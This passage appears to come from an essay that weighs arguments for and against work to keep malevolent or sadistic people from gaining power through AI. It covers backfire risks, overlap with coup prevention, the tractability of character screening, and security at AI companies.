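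These are good reasons to think that preventing carelessness isn't enough. They are weaker reasons to go beyond coup prevention, because people who work on preventing coups already assume that someone wants to misuse AI. The remaining difference is that safeguards against coups restrict how much power someone has and how he gets it, so a malevolent person who inherits a small country or founds a successful company may not violate them.

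Buhler also acknowledges that ordinary security would stop many malevolent people without anyone having to identify them. For instance, a thief with no cruel intentions might steal a model and sell it to a buyer who has such intentions. Better security would prevent the theft even if nobody knew anything about the buyer's personality.

### Whether the work could backfire

Most people will never think of using AI to create suffering on a vast scale, and research on how to prevent it might give someone the idea. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* treats this danger as the main challenge for the field. Buhler doesn't know whether the effect is large, and asks for historical evidence on what happened when sadism and similar traits became better known. He also mentions that publicity could help by persuading more people that sadism is horrible and encouraging those with sadistic tendencies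 to overcome them.

The danger of publishing this research probably varies a great deal by subject. Sadists already know about torture, so a study of how to vet chief executives is unlikely to teach them much. Detailed plans for abusing digital minds, or instructions for passing a personality test, could do more harm. Researchers can avoid publishing those and still work on screening and security.

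Buhler's second objection would hold even if the work made sadists less powerful. Sadistic rulers may be more likely than others to destroy civilisation. Keeping them out of power could then leave more people and AI systems in control of the long-term future, with more opportunities for conflicts, some of which could cause enormous suffering. There may also be harmful side effects that nobody has thought of.

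This argument would also count against many other things that help humanity survive, including preventing nuclear war. Someone who thinks survival is bad on balance might accept that conclusion. For anyone else, the argument is a reason to prefer measures that also make conflict less likely, but a very weak reason to leave sadists in power.

### Overlap and tractability

Some critics think the field adds little because people already do most of this work under other names. Althaus and Baumann concede much of this. Democracy, the separation of powers and checks and balances all limit malevolent rulers, and tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or defend the rule of law. *What is malevolence?* lists decentralising power as one possible way to reduce malevolent influence. But Althaus and Baumann reply that some of the work, such as tests of character, remains neglected.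 The overlap also doesn't mean that AI takeovers get enough attention, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI concentrates power.

A harder objection is that the measures won't work. There is no established treatment for malevolence, and a good test may be expensive to develop. Some voters want a ruthless leader, and companies may want one too, since someone without scruples can be a good negotiator. Althaus and Baumann reply that a test could be useful even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it. Candidates would have a reason to volunteer, because passing would help show that they were trustworthy. This is plausible if the test is good, but until someone develops one, the case for screening depends mostly on better background checks.

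### When the extra work is worth doing

Work against malevolent influence adds a lot if power is likely to stay divided for a long time and the people who choose who holds it can still reject a bad candidate. For example, a company's board can refuse to appoint such a person, and a government can refuse to let them lead a settlement to another star. The work would be most useful before machines replace the people who could later remove a bad leader. It would also be valuable if someone with a small share of power could cause a great deal of suffering, as might be possible with digital minds.

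Work against malevolent influence adds little to safeguards against concentrated power if one actor is likely to take over anyway, or if people who attempt takeovers are so much crueller than other rulers that stopping them removes nearly all the danger. It also adds little in countries where a dictator already chooses his own successor, because outsiders can do little about the ruler's character, though they may be able to limit his access to AI chips.

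Work against malevolence becomes harmful if people trust a test that the worst candidates can cheat, or if the powers that exclude cruel regimes use their control over chips to dominate everyone else. Better security at AI companies carries less of both risks, and it is worth having whether the person misusing their systems is sadistic or merely ambitious. As part of that security, the companies could run background checks on their leaders without waiting for a perfect test of malevolence.
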